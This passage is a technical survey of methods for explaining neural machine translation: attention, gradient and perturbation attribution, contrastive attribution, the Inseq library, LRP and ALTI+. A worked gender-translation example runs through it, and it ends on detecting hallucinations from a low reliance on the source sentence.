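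They first examined BERT, a language model that reads text but does not translate it. BERT gives large weights to the marker that separates two passages, and earlier researchers had suspected that this was a way of adding no information. The vector lengths support this idea, because the marker's vector tended to be shorter when its weight was larger (a rank correlation of −0.69). The translation model showed a similar pattern for the marker at the end of the source sentence.

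Using lengths instead of weights reduced the best layer's error rate from 47.7% to 41.4% without the correction by one word, and from 29.8% to 25.0% with it. With the correction, the layer with the greatest average length was also the best one, so an analyst could find it without human annotations. Without the correction, choosing a layer this way gave an error rate of 83.0%, which Kobayashi and colleagues left for later work to explain.

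The error rates are weak evidence of the method's accuracy. Better support comes from the formula, which describes exactly what the head computes. The method is still not enough for the doctor's sentence. Suppose the vector at "The" has a length of 1 and the one at "her" a length of 2. Their contributions are 0.60 and 0.10, so "The" still comes out well ahead. But length does not show which words' scores a vector raises. The larger contribution, from "The", could raise the scores of "La" and "El" by the same amount, while the smaller one, from "her", raises only "La" and so decides between them.

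In *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) reply differently to the criticism of attention. They agree that a Transformer's attention weights systematically misalign words, and attribute the errors to uninformative source tokens, such as the end marker, that receive much of the weight. They argue that the model uses these tokens to control the relative contributions of the source sentence and the target prefix to the next word.

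For example, a heavy weight on the end marker while the model writes the "a" in "Llamó a María" is a bad alignment, but it can correctly indicate that the model took little from the source at that step. The short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues found at the end marker fit this reading. So does the finding that function words survive when the weights are altered, because the prefix is often enough to predict them. Attention can therefore align badly and still reflect what the model used. But even if we know that the model relied heavily on the source sentence when it wrote "La", we still don't know which word made the article feminine.

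### Writing the links into the output

Developers can also train a model to write its links down as part of the translation. Stahlberg, Saunders and Byrne (2018), in *An Operation Sequence Model for Explainable Neural Machine Translation*, trained a Transformer to produce a series of operations instead of plain text. The operations control a read head, which is a position in the source sentence, and a write head, which is a position in the translation:

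- INSERT(t) writes the token t at the write head.
- POP_SRC moves the read head to the next source token.
- SET_MARKER leaves a marker in the translation, so that the write head can return there.
- JMP_BWD and JMP_FWD move the write head to the nearest marker on the left or right.

For example, "her night shift" becomes "su turno nocturno" in Spanish, which puts the noun before its modifier. The translation starts as a single marker, X₁, and the model writes to the left of the marker where the write head is.

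| Operation | Read head during the operation | Translation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| INSERT(su) | her | su X₁ |
| POP_SRC | her | su X₁ |
| SET_MARKER | night | su X₂ X₁ |
| INSERT(nocturno) | night | su X₂ nocturno X₁ |
| POP_SRC | night | su X₂ nocturno X₁ |
| JMP_BWD | shift | su X₂ nocturno X₁ |
| INSERT(turno) | shift | su turno X₂ nocturno X₁ |
| POP_SRC | shift | su turno X₂ nocturno X₁ |

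Deleting the markers leaves the finished phrase. Each target word is linked to the source word that was at the read head when the model wrote the target word, so "turno" is linked to "shift" and "nocturno" to "night".

Translation quality fell only slightly, and not in every language pair. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, BLEU fell from 37.6 to 37.1 for Spanish to English, but rose from 37.5 to 38.4 for Portuguese and from 28.1 to 28.8 for Japanese. However, the system's output is longer, training took 350,000 steps instead of 250,000, and the search kept eight partial translations instead of four. About 7.5% of the sequences for the Japanese test set also broke the system's rules when the search program did not enforce them.

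The links can help find errors. In one Portuguese sentence about body shape, the model wrote "abroad" and linked it to the source word "exterior". Stahlberg and colleagues also report an alignment error rate of 21.5% on Japanese, compared with 63.7% for links taken from an LSTM's attention. But GIZA++ supplied both the training links and the answer key, so the low error rate mostly shows that the model had learned to imitate GIZA++.

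They call the operation sequence self-explanatory. It does explain the word correspondences, because the model has to produce them to produce the translation, but it does not explain why the model chose a word. The design allows each target token only one source token, so "La" would be linked to "The" and could not also be linked to "her". The Transformer that produces the operations is unchanged and can draw on the whole source sentence at every step, including when it chooses between INSERT(La) and INSERT(El). One of its attention heads did follow the read head closely, which suggests some connection between the links and the computation, but the design does not require one.

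### Attention since 2024

Some recent work still evaluates attention by its resemblance to word alignments. Mishra (2024), in *Advancing Explainability in Neural Machine Translation*, used two measures on English-to-German translations. Entropy measures how widely the weights for a target word are spread:

H = −Σⱼ αⱼ log αⱼ

The entropy of the attention weights in the row for "La" is 1.23, compared with 1.79 if all six weights were equal. Alignment agreement is the average attention weight on the word pairs that the statistical program FastAlign links. If FastAlign links "La" to "The", that pair's weight of 0.60 is included in the average. Average entropy fell from 0.320 in the smallest of three models to 0.273 in the largest, while BLEU rose from 15.8 to 19.6. Lower entropy was also associated with higher agreement, and Mishra concludes that the larger models' attention is more interpretable.

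The evidence for this is weak. Mishra gives no correlation coefficients, and agreement with FastAlign measures at most how plausible the attention looks. Moradi and colleagues had already found that sharper attention, though easier to read, was no more accurate under their stress tests. Training for low entropy roughly halved the entropy of their Czech-to-English model, but the share of words that changed under all three tests fell from 78% to 73% for content words and stayed at 33% for function words.

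*Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (Papi, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) measures how much attention leaves out in models that transcribe or translate speech. It compares the attention weights with maps of how strongly each part of the input influenced the output. Cross-attention captured about 50% of the input's relevance. It captured 52–75% at best when compared with maps for the encoder's output, where the encoder's mixing of positions no longer matters, so mixing is probably not the only reason attention is incomplete. The maps come from explanation methods that make errors too, so the percentages measure agreement between two imperfect accounts. How attention compares with such methods in text translation is a separate question, although Nourbakhsh and colleagues found that feeding either attention weights or these methods' scores into another model's cross-attention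 rarely improved its translations.

Large language models make the procedure harder because they have no cross-attention. The nearest equivalent is their self-attention from the translation back to the source sentence in the prompt. *Salute the Classic* (2024) averaged these weights over the 32 layers of a language model trained to translate. For "Heute gehe ich in den Park" ("Today, I'm going to the park"), nearly every piece of the English sentence had its largest weight on the German preposition "in", so the largest-weight rule would link nearly all of the translation to that one word. The paper relates this pattern to earlier evidence that language models collect information from many tokens in a single one.

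Averaging may be wrong for these models, since only some heads concentrate on the source. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) calls these "source heads". *AlignAtt4LLM* (2026) selects such heads for simultaneous speech translation, which has to begin before the speaker has finished. The developers first used GPT-5-mini to align the words of some sample translations. They then scored every head of a Gemma model by how often its largest weight matched those alignments, and kept the best eight for each language pair. In 78 test cases, 81% of the attention still fell on parts of the prompt outside the source text, and only 17% on the source.

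The translation system uses the links only to decide which words of a draft to accept. They have to point to roughly the right place in the source, but they don't have to show the reason for a word. Anyone who wants to use the same heads for an explanation would have to test them again, because they were selected for agreement with GPT-5-mini's alignments. In the doctor's sentence, a head would score a point for linking "La" to "The", but not for linking it to "her".

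## Scoring the influence of each word

Attention weights connect positions inside the network, where the position of "doctor" may already contain information from "her". Attribution methods instead mostly give each input token a score, called an attribution, for how much it contributed to an output token by any route through the network. As with attention, the result is a grid with one score for each pair of input and output tokens.

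*Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023) sorts the methods into three groups. Gradient-based methods measure how sensitive the output is to each input, perturbation-based methods change the input and compare the outputs, and internals-based methods use values such as attention weights. In the formulas below, F is the number to explain, such as P(La), and xᵢ is the embedding of input word i.

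### Gradients

The simplest score is the size of the gradient at each word's embedding:

gradient norm(i) = ‖∂F/∂xᵢ‖

If a tiny change to the embedding of "her" would change P(La) a lot, "her" gets a high score. The gradient is a vector with one number for each dimension of the embedding. To turn it into a single score, Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation*, add up the absolute values of the numbers (the L1 norm), while Nourbakhsh and colleagues take the ordinary length of the vector (the L2 norm). Neither norm can be negative, so the score doesn't show whether "her" makes "La" more or less probable.

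Software computes gradients in a backward pass, which works through the network from the output to the input. Li and colleagues point out that training needs one backward pass for a whole sentence, but an explanation needs one for each output word. Explaining the translation of the doctor's sentence therefore takes five backward passes.

The second method multiplies each number in the embedding by its gradient and adds up the products:

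input × gradient(i) = xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ

This score is based on the idea that a feature matters if the output is sensitive to it and the feature is present. If F were a weighted sum of the inputs, the score would be the exact contribution of each word. The score can be negative, and it takes no more computation than the gradient norm.

Both methods fail where the function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

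f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, and multiplying it by the input still gives 0. Neither method gives x any credit, although without x the output would be 0 instead of 1. A translation model could behave in the same way if a sentence made it very clear that the doctor is a woman. P(La) would be close to 1, a slightly weaker "her" would not change it, and the gradient would be close to zero because the evidence was so strong.

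Input × gradient can also score an input far too highly. For example, max(0, x − 10) is zero until x passes 10. At x = 10.1, the output is 0.1, but the gradient is 1, so x gets a score of 10.1.

### Comparing the sentence with a baseline

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced, avoids both errors by measuring the gradient at many points instead of one. The analyst chooses a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, and moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input:

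integrated gradients(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the path runs from x = 0 to x = 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying the average by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the rise in the output.

The match is guaranteed because the attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. If P(La) is 0.70 for the doctor's sentence and 0.10 for the baseline, and only the source sentence changes along the path, the scores of the five source words must add up to 0.60.

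Software approximates the integral with a sum over a number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest 20 to 300 gradient computations. In *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance*, He, Tu and colleagues (2019) applied the method to translation and chose 300 steps, which would mean about 1,500 gradient computations for the five Spanish words. In one of their examples, an English-to-French model translated "It has always taken place" as "Elle a toujours eu lieu". The contribution of "always" to "toujours" was 0.72, and that of "It" to "a" was −0.20, meaning "It" made "a" less probable.

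A cheaper method is DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. It also compares the input with a baseline, which they call a reference, but takes one large step instead of many small ones. For each unit in the network, the software divides the change in the unit's output by the change in its input:

multiplier = Δoutput / Δinput

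It then combines the multipliers from layer to layer, the way a backward pass combines gradients, and multiplies the result by the change in the input. For f at x = 2, the multiplier is 1/2 and the contribution is 2 × 1/2 = 1, the same as with integrated gradients. The contributions again add up to the total change in the output, and each output word needs only one backward pass.

Sundararajan and colleagues show that two networks can produce identical outputs for every input and still get different DeepLIFT scores, because the scores depend on how each network arranges its calculation. DeepLIFT's basic rules also cover only weighted sums and functions of a single input. Attention multiplies a weight by a value vector, and both depend on the sentence, so software that applies DeepLIFT to Transformers needs a further rule or an approximation.

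### Removing a word

Prediction difference needs no gradients. The analyst removes a word and measures how far the probability of the output word y falls:

prediction difference(i) = P(y | x, prefix) − P(y | x without word i, prefix)

Li and colleagues remove a word by replacing its embedding with zeros. If the analyst supplies the Spanish translation instead of letting the model generate it, one forward pass gives the probability of every word in the translation. Scoring the five source words then takes six forward passes, one for the full sentence and one for each removal.

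The result is easy to interpret because it comes from running the model on a changed sentence. But this method can miss a word's influence when another word carries the same information. In "The doctor blamed herself for her mistake", both "herself" and "her" suggest that the doctor is a woman, so the model may keep the feminine "La" when either one is missing. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with a network whose output is the sum of two inputs but never more than 1. When both inputs are 1, removing either leaves the output at 1, so both get a score of 0, and their gradients are also 0. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT give each input a score of 0.5 when the baseline is all zeros.

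Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can divide credit differently. For min(1, 3), which returns the smaller number, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the 1. The Shapley value averages each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added, and gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these results somewhat subjective.

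Value zeroing removes a word inside an attention layer instead of at the input. The method comes from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023). The analyst sets the value vector at position j to zero and leaves the queries and keys alone, so the attention weights stay the same. The score is the cosine distance between the vectors that the layer produces at position i with and without the change:

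value zeroing(i, j) = 1 − cos(hᵢ without j, hᵢ)

If the vector still points in the same direction, the score is 0, even if its length has changed. Unlike an attention weight, the score depends on the contents of the value vector. However, zeroing the encoder state at "doctor" also removes any information the encoder has mixed into it from "her". The original experiments covered only encoder models. Nourbakhsh and colleagues later used the method on translation models, averaging its scores over the layers.

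| Method | Can a score be negative? | Work for the doctor's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | No | 5 backward passes |
| Input × gradient | Yes | 5 backward passes |
| Integrated gradients, 300 steps | Yes | About 1,500 backward passes |
| DeepLIFT | Yes | 5 backward passes and a run on the baseline |
| Prediction difference | Yes | 6 forward passes |
| Value zeroing | No | 5 recomputations in each layer |

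The table counts only scores for source words. Prediction difference needs more computation as the input gets longer, though it appears to need little here, and methods that try many combinations of changes need far more. Nourbakhsh and colleagues left out many perturbation-based methods because they would have taken too long to run on 220,000 sentence pairs per language.

### Why "La" rather than "El"

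Suppose that an analyst removes "The", "doctor" and "her" in turn and records the probabilities of the first Spanish word (the numbers are invented):

| Source sentence | P(La) | P(El) | All other words | Drop in P(La) | Drop in ln(P(La)/P(El)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | | |
| Without "The" | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Without "doctor" | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
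| Without "her" | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 2.35 |

According to the drops in P(La), "her" matters most, but "The" and "doctor" together account for 0.30 of the total of 0.80. Without "The" or "doctor", "La" and "El" both lose probability to other words such as "Una", so these two source words help explain why the translation begins with a definite article. Without "her", probability moves from "La" to "El", and the total for all other words stays at 0.05.

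The last column gives the log ratio for the contrastive question. It is ln(0.70/0.25) = 1.03 for the complete sentence. It falls to 1.00 without "The", to 0.92 without "doctor", and to −1.32 without "her", when the model gives "El" the higher probability. Removing "her" accounts for 94% of the sum of the three drops.

Sarti and colleagues credit this kind of comparison, contrastive attribution, to Yin and Neubig. The analyst only has to change the number to explain. If y is the word the model wrote and ŷ is the alternative, then

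F = ln P(y) − ln P(ŷ)

F equals the difference between the two words' raw scores, so anything that raises both scores equally cancels out. Gradients, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and deletion all work with this F. Attention weights and value zeroing don't, because their scores are the same whichever alternative word the analyst chooses.

A mistranslation that Sarti and colleagues analysed shows what goes wrong without the contrast. The multilingual model M2M-100 translated "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch as "De leraar verliest zijn baan", which makes the teacher a man and changes "her" to "his" ("zijn"). When input × gradient was used to score the influence of each word in the source and the prefix on "zijn", "her" scored highest at 0.21, compared with 0.13 for "leraar" (male teacher) and 0.03 for "teacher". As an explanation of the gender, this would mean that the model wrote "his"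 because of "her". More probably, "her" led the model to write a possessive, and something else made it masculine.

Sarti and colleagues suspect a general bias towards masculine forms, which would also explain "leraar". They replaced "leraar" with the gender-neutral "leerkracht" in a translation with the correct pronoun, "haar", and subtracted one set of scores from the other. The score of the Dutch noun was 0.18 higher for "haar" than for "zijn". This supports the idea that the noun matters, but the two translations differ in both the noun and the pronoun. To explain why the model chose "zijn" rather than "haar", an analyst would have to keep "De leraar verliest" fixed and compare only the two pronouns.

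### When only the translations are visible

Most commercial systems do not let customers compute any of these scores. For such systems, *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2017) presents a three-step method that needs only the inputs and the translations.

1. A separate network, a variational autoencoder, writes variations of the source sentence. It encodes the sentence as a vector, adds random noise, and decodes the result. In their English-to-German experiments, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used 100 variations of each sentence and collected translations of them all.
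2. For each word yⱼ in the original translation, a logistic regression predicts whether the word appears in the new translations:

   P(yⱼ appears) = σ(θ₁ⱼφ₁ + θ₂ⱼφ₂ + … + θₙⱼφₙ)

φᵢ is 1 if source word i is still in the variation and 0 otherwise, and σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The coefficient θᵢⱼ is the attribution. The regression is Bayesian, so each coefficient comes with an estimate of its uncertainty.
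3. An optimisation program divides the source and target words into groups, cutting as few strong links as possible and taking the uncertainties into account. This reduces hundreds of separate scores for a long sentence to a few groups of related words.

For the doctor's sentence, the variations might include "The doctor finished his shift" and "The nurse finished her shift". If "La" appears mainly in translations of sentences that contain "her", the link between the two words gets a high coefficient.

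The best evidence for the method comes from a bias that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola planted in the training data. They added "However" to the English side of about 6,000 examples whose French side used the informal "tu", and mixed these with a million examples without "however". The trained model translated "However, you might think this is good" with "tu", and the method linked "However" strongly to "tu". When they removed "However" from the sentence, the model switched to the formal register, as the explanation implied.

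They also used the method on Microsoft's Azure translation service, which preferred masculine French forms for doctors and professors. The method linked "doctor" to "ce", the masculine "this", and they thought grammar didn't explain the strength of the link. The link may be harmless, since "ce" has to agree with "médecin", the masculine French noun for "doctor".

The method loses information because it only records whether a word appears. In the deletion table, removing "The" lowers P(La) from 0.70 to 0.60, but a system that uses greedy search still writes "La". A customer would only see a change when "her" is removed. The variations also have to make sense. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's autoencoder turned "Students said they looked forward to his class" into "Students know they looked forward to his meal" and, with more noise, into "What having they: visit to his language?" A translation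 of the last one is weak evidence about the original sentence. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola note that variations can be produced in other ways, and a current language model would probably write better ones.

### Choices that change the scores

#### The baseline

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a baseline of zero embeddings, and He and colleagues used a sequence of them as long as the source sentence. Sundararajan and colleagues also recommend checking that the model's output for the baseline is close to zero. In translation it may not be, because many Spanish sentences start with an article regardless of the source. Suppose the model gives "La" a probability of 0.15 and "El" 0.30 for five zero vectors. The log-ratio of "La" to "El" at the baseline is then −0.69, so contrastive attributions have to add up to 1.72, the full change from favouring "El" to favouring "La", instead of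 1.03, the lead of "La" in the actual translation.

Shrikumar and colleagues advise asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For a question about gender, the baseline might be "The doctor finished his shift". Four of the five embeddings then stay the same, so xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for them, and integrated gradients attributes the whole difference in output to "her". This is correct but not very informative, because the analyst could get the same number by running the model on both sentences. It also can't show whether "shift" mattered. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that input × gradient, which doesn't require the analyst to choose a baseline, implicitly uses a baseline of zeros.

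Deletion involves a similar choice about what, if anything, to put in the word's place. He et al. compared deleting words, replacing their embeddings with zeros, and substituting other words of the same grammatical class. In Chinese-to-English translation, deletion damaged the output most and substitution least. Deleting a word can leave abnormal English, such as "The doctor finished shift", and Sundararajan et al. warn that a score may fall simply because the network never saw anything like the changed input in training.

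#### From many numbers to one score

Gradient-based methods give each word a vector, which the analyst has to reduce to one score. Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions and input × gradient gave (0.6, −0.4) for one word and (0.3, −0.8) for another. Adding up the numbers gives 0.2 and −0.5, so the first word raises F and the second lowers it. The lengths of the vectors are 0.72 and 0.85, so by that measure the second word looks more important. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found that lengths always worked better than averages in their evaluation, but lengths don't show whether a word raises or lowers F. They also break completeness, since the lengths of integrated-gradients vectors no longer add up to F(x) − F(x′).

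Combining the scores of word pieces into one score per word can also change the ranking. Suppose that "anaesthetist" consists of four pieces that score 0.10 each, and that "her" scores 0.30. "Anaesthetist" ranks first if the analyst adds up the scores of its pieces and second if she averages them. Combining pieces of the output needs even more care. If the model writes "doctora" as "doctor" and "a", only the second piece shows the gender. The source word "doctor" might score 0.60 for the first piece and 0.10 for the second, while "her" scores 0.05 and 0.50. If the analyst averages the scores over the whole Spanish word, "doctor" leads by 0.35 to 0.28, which hides the influence of "her" on the gender.

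Many analysts then rescale the scores to compare words or methods. Nourbakhsh et al. set the lowest score for each output word to 0 and the highest to 1. This would turn the drops in P(La) of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.50 into 0, 0.25 and 1, as if "The" had no influence. A softmax would turn them into 0.28, 0.31 and 0.41, which makes them look similar. He et al. applied a softmax after adding up each source word's contributions to the whole translation. In their French example, the totals for "always" and "It" were 0.91 and 0.23, but the final scores were 0.22 and 0.12.

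#### Probability or log-probability

Li et al. and He et al. both explain the probability P of an output word, not its logarithm. For a single output word, switching to the logarithm doesn't change which deletion matters most, because a larger drop in P is also a larger drop in ln P. The choice does matter when an analyst compares output words. A fall in P from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers ln P by 0.69, while a fall from 0.70 to 0.60, which is ten times as large, lowers it by only 0.15.

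The choice also affects the flat regions where gradients fail. If the raw score of "La" rises by a tiny amount ε, its probability P rises by P(1 − P)ε. That is 0.21ε when P is 0.70 but only about 0.01ε when P is 0.99, so the gradient shrinks as the model becomes more certain. Its log-probability rises by (1 − P)ε, which also shrinks. The log-ratio of "La" to "El" rises by ε whatever P is. Asking a contrastive question therefore avoids the flatness of the final softmax, though the layers below may still be flat.

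#### The model's own output or a reference translation

He and colleagues computed their scores for translations that the model had produced. If an analyst uses a human translation instead, such as "La médica acabó su turno", the scores explain why the model gave "médica" its probability, perhaps only 0.05, but do not explain "doctora". Sarti and colleagues also warn users about forced text that differs greatly from a model's natural output. To explain an actual translation, the analyst should use the model's own output and introduce the alternative only at the word in question.

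#### Signs of a bad choice

Some mistakes are visible in the results:

- The integrated gradients, before any lengths are taken, do not add up to F(x) − F(x′). The calculation needs more steps.
- Nearly all gradients are close to zero for a word that the model was almost certain about. The function is probably flat there, so the words may still have had a strong influence.
- The scores look the same when the analyst forces "El" instead of "La". They do not answer the question about gender.
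- Removing a word shifts most of the probability to words that are neither of the two in question. The change may have damaged the whole sentence.
- The most important word changes when the analyst switches to another reasonable baseline or way of combining numbers. The explanation then depends on that choice at least as much as on the model.

### What Inseq automates

Inseq is a free Python library that carries out most of these steps for openly available models. In three lines of code, a user can load a model with an attribution method, supply a sentence, and display the scores. The library generates the translation and computes the attributions one output token at a time. By 2023 it included gradients, input × gradient, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, attention and deletion, and Nourbakhsh and colleagues have since used it for value zeroing.

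Inseq's options correspond to many of the choices above. Users can supply a translation for the model to follow, include or leave out the target prefix, and set how the library joins word pieces and reduces vectors to single scores. They can use the `contrast_prob_diff` setting to explain the difference between two words' probabilities instead of one probability, or define their own quantity to explain. In the doctor's example, the difference is 0.45. Deleting "The" lowers it by 0.07, deleting "doctor" by 0.15 and deleting "her" by 1.00. "Her" then accounts for 82% of the total, compared with 94% for the log-ratio. Inseq also supports language models without a separate encoder, where the words of the instruction receive scores along with the source sentence.

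Sarti and colleagues used the library to study gender bias in a Turkish-to-English Marian-MT model. They put 49 occupations into the Turkish sentence "O bir …" ("He/She is a …"), where the pronoun "o" can mean he, she or it. The model chose "she" only five times. They then forced the model to produce both "She" and "He" and compared the results with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States. The difference in probability between the two pronouns followed these percentages fairly well (a rank correlation of −0.44). The difference in attribution for the occupation did not, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.17 for the three methods they tried. Sarti's summary of his doctoral thesis, *From Insights to Impact* (2026), concludes that contrastive attribution can effectively identify biased output. In this experiment, though, the probabilities showed the bias most clearly,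 and they can be computed without an attribution method.

Inseq makes it easy to compare methods, but the 2023 version could not measure whether their scores were faithful to the model. Sarti and colleagues tell users to check results case by case and not to use the explanations in high-risk settings or show them to end users.

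## Measuring reliance on the source, the target prefix and the wider context

Scores for single words do not directly show how much of a translation comes from the source sentence and how much from the target prefix, the words the model has already written. When a model writes "doctora" after "La", both contexts support the word and relying mostly on the prefix does no harm, but the translation suffers if the model stops using the source altogether. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a system that translates a sentence about a marvellous view from a window as "The staff were very friendly and helpful". Researchers call such output a hallucination because it is detached from the source.

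To compare the two contexts, an analyst needs scores that give each one a share of a fixed total, which gradient norms don't do.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes a number that the model has computed, such as the raw score of "doctora", and divides it among the inputs by working backwards through the network. Bach and colleagues developed the method for image classifiers in 2015, and Ding, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation*, adapted it to translation. Each unit j passes its relevance R(j) back to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

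R(i ← j) = R(j) · xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ

Here xᵢ is the value of input i and wᵢⱼ is the weight that connects it to unit j. The fractions for one unit add up to 1, so the total relevance is the same in every layer, which is known as the conservation rule.

Take a tiny network with one input for the source, s = 2, and one for the prefix, p = 1 (all numbers are invented):

h₁ = 1.5s + p = 3 + 1 = 4
h₂ = 0.5s + p = 1 + 1 = 2
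output = 2h₁ + h₂ = 8 + 2 = 10

1. The output has a relevance of 10. It passes 8 to h₁ and 2 to h₂.
2. Three quarters of h₁ came from the source, so h₁ passes 6 to s and 2 to p.
3. Half of h₂ came from each input, so h₂ passes 1 to s and 1 to p.
4. The source has received 7 and the prefix 3, which makes their shares 70% and 30%.

Ding and colleagues used the method to examine errors in a Chinese-to-English model, an older recurrent network trained on 1.25 million sentence pairs. One source sentence said that Pakistan's president had won votes of confidence in the senate and the house, but the model left out the house. At the step where the model ended its translation, attention pointed to the source word for "house", while the relevance scores pointed to the end marker and to "senate", the last word of the translation.

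In another case the model left out the Chinese word for "not" and reversed the meaning. Both attention and relevance ranked that word highest at the step where the model should have translated it. Ding and colleagues suggest that "will talk", which the model had just written, determined the next word. A word can therefore score high without being translated. The paper describes a handful of such cases and does not test how accurate the scores are.

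Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, extended LRP to the Transformer and used it to measure shares. They first had to deal with negative contributions. If h₁ were 3 − 1 = 2, the basic rule would assign 150% of its relevance to the source and −50% to the prefix, and these are not shares in any useful sense. Voita and colleagues used a general rule with separate weights for positive and negative contributions:

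R(i ← j) = R(j) · (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺ + β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / zⱼ⁻), with α + β = 1

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution xᵢwᵢⱼ, ⁺ and ⁻ mark its positive and negative parts, and zⱼ⁺ and zⱼ⁻ are the totals of those parts. They set α to 1 and β to 0, so evidence against a word gets no relevance, and in this example the source would get all the relevance of h₁. They chose this setting partly for plausibility, because equal weights had produced heatmaps that did not look reasonable to them.

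In an encoder-decoder model, some relevance passes from the decoder to the encoder at every decoder layer. The shares of all source and prefix tokens still add up to 1. At the first step there is no prefix, so the source share is always 1 and cannot help explain "La". The source share becomes informative at "doctora", where the model can use the article it has just written.

### How the shares change during generation and training

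Voita and colleagues trained English-to-French models on 1 million to 30 million sentence pairs and averaged the shares over 1,000 pairs of the same length. The source share fell as the translation grew longer, with a large drop at the end marker. They had expected the general decline because a longer prefix leaves less doubt about which source words to use next and gives the model more text to stay consistent with.

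The model used the source more after a prefix it had written itself than after one from a human translation. Measuring the source share on human translations may therefore underestimate how much the model normally uses the source. When Voita and colleagues supplied the beginning of an unrelated French sentence as the prefix, the source share dropped sharply at every position, even when the prefix was only one token long.

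This weakness may come from training. Under teacher forcing, a model trains only on correct prefixes, but in use it continues its own text, including any mistakes. Minimum risk training avoids this mismatch by having the model produce whole translations and scoring those. The model trained this way kept the highest source share after a random prefix among those Voita and colleagues compared. Replacing 10% of the target tokens with random ones during ordinary training also raised the share. Earlier work had found that minimum risk training reduces hallucinations, so the results fit the idea that hallucinating models rely too much on the prefix.

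Models trained on more data relied more on the source and concentrated on fewer source tokens. In the model trained on a million pairs, the source share fell, rose, and then fell again during training as the model slowly converged. After about 20,000 training batches, the set of tokens that most influenced its predictions was already close to final.

### ALTI+

Voita and colleagues reported averages over a dataset. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) introduced ALTI+ in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* to calculate shares for single predictions. The method measures contributions within each layer, then multiplies them through the layers.

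Ferrando and colleagues start from the same sum of vectors as Kobayashi and colleagues, but include the residual connection, a shortcut that adds a position's previous vector to the new one, and the normalisation that follows. Instead of the length of each vector v, they measure how close it comes to the output o:

closeness(v) = max(0, ‖o‖ − ‖o − v‖)

The bars stand for the sum of the absolute values of a vector's numbers. Each vector's contribution is its closeness divided by the total closeness. Suppose the output (3, 1) is the sum of (2, 1) and (1, 0). The output has a size of 4, and the two vectors are at distances of 1 and 3 from it. Subtracting these distances from 4 gives closeness values of 3 and 1, so the vectors contribute 75% and 25%.

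The second step follows information along every route. Suppose that 30% of the encoder state at "doctor" comes from "her", and that the decoder takes 50% of its output from that state. This route contributes 50% × 30% = 15%. If the decoder also takes 10% from the state at "her", and 80% of that state comes from "her", the direct route adds 8%. "Her" then contributes 23% in total, whereas the cross-attention layer alone would show 10%. Multiplying the contribution tables of successive layers adds up all such routes. The prefix contributes through the decoder's self-attention and residual connections, and ALTI+ divides this contribution among the prefix tokens.

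The encoder mixes a substantial amount of information between positions. In a German-to-English model, only 41% of the final encoder state at a position came from the word at that position, and in a larger multilingual model the figure was a little over 47%. Ferrando and colleagues also found that cross-attention puts more weight on the source's end marker when more information comes from the target prefix. This supports the earlier suggestion that the model takes little from the source by putting heavy weight on the end marker.

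The multiplication assumes that a state passes on its contents in proportion. But the decoder might take only the gender from the state at "doctor". If nearly all of that information came from "her", 0.15 would be too low. ALTI+ also leaves out the final softmax and the feed-forward part of each decoder layer, which transforms the vectors further. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore cannot explain different output words separately. Like attention weights, it gives the same scores for "La" as for "El".

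To test whether the source share falls during hallucinations, they inserted an unknown-word marker into the prefix. In translations whose BLEU score fell from at least 20 to at most 3, the source had little influence on the output. They also found much lower source shares for translation from English into Zulu and Xhosa than into French and Spanish. They suspect that the model processes text in a language it has learned poorly as it would a damaged prefix, but say this needs more research.

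### Detecting hallucinations from a low source share

Dale and colleagues tested ALTI+ on hallucinations that occurred without such interference. They used a dataset that Guerreiro and colleagues had built from 1.8 million German-to-English translations by one Transformer. Ten methods selected 3,415 suspicious translations, and professional annotators labelled 323 of them as hallucinations, 1,044 as less severe errors and the rest as correct. Some hallucinations were fully detached, meaning that nothing in the translation had support in the source.

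Dale and colleagues averaged the source share over all target tokens in each translation. They compared this average with the translation model's average log-probability per token, which had been the best detector until then, and with COMET-QE, a quality estimation model. They also tried two other outside models. LaBSE turns sentences from different languages into vectors and compares them, and XNLI estimates whether each sentence implies the other.

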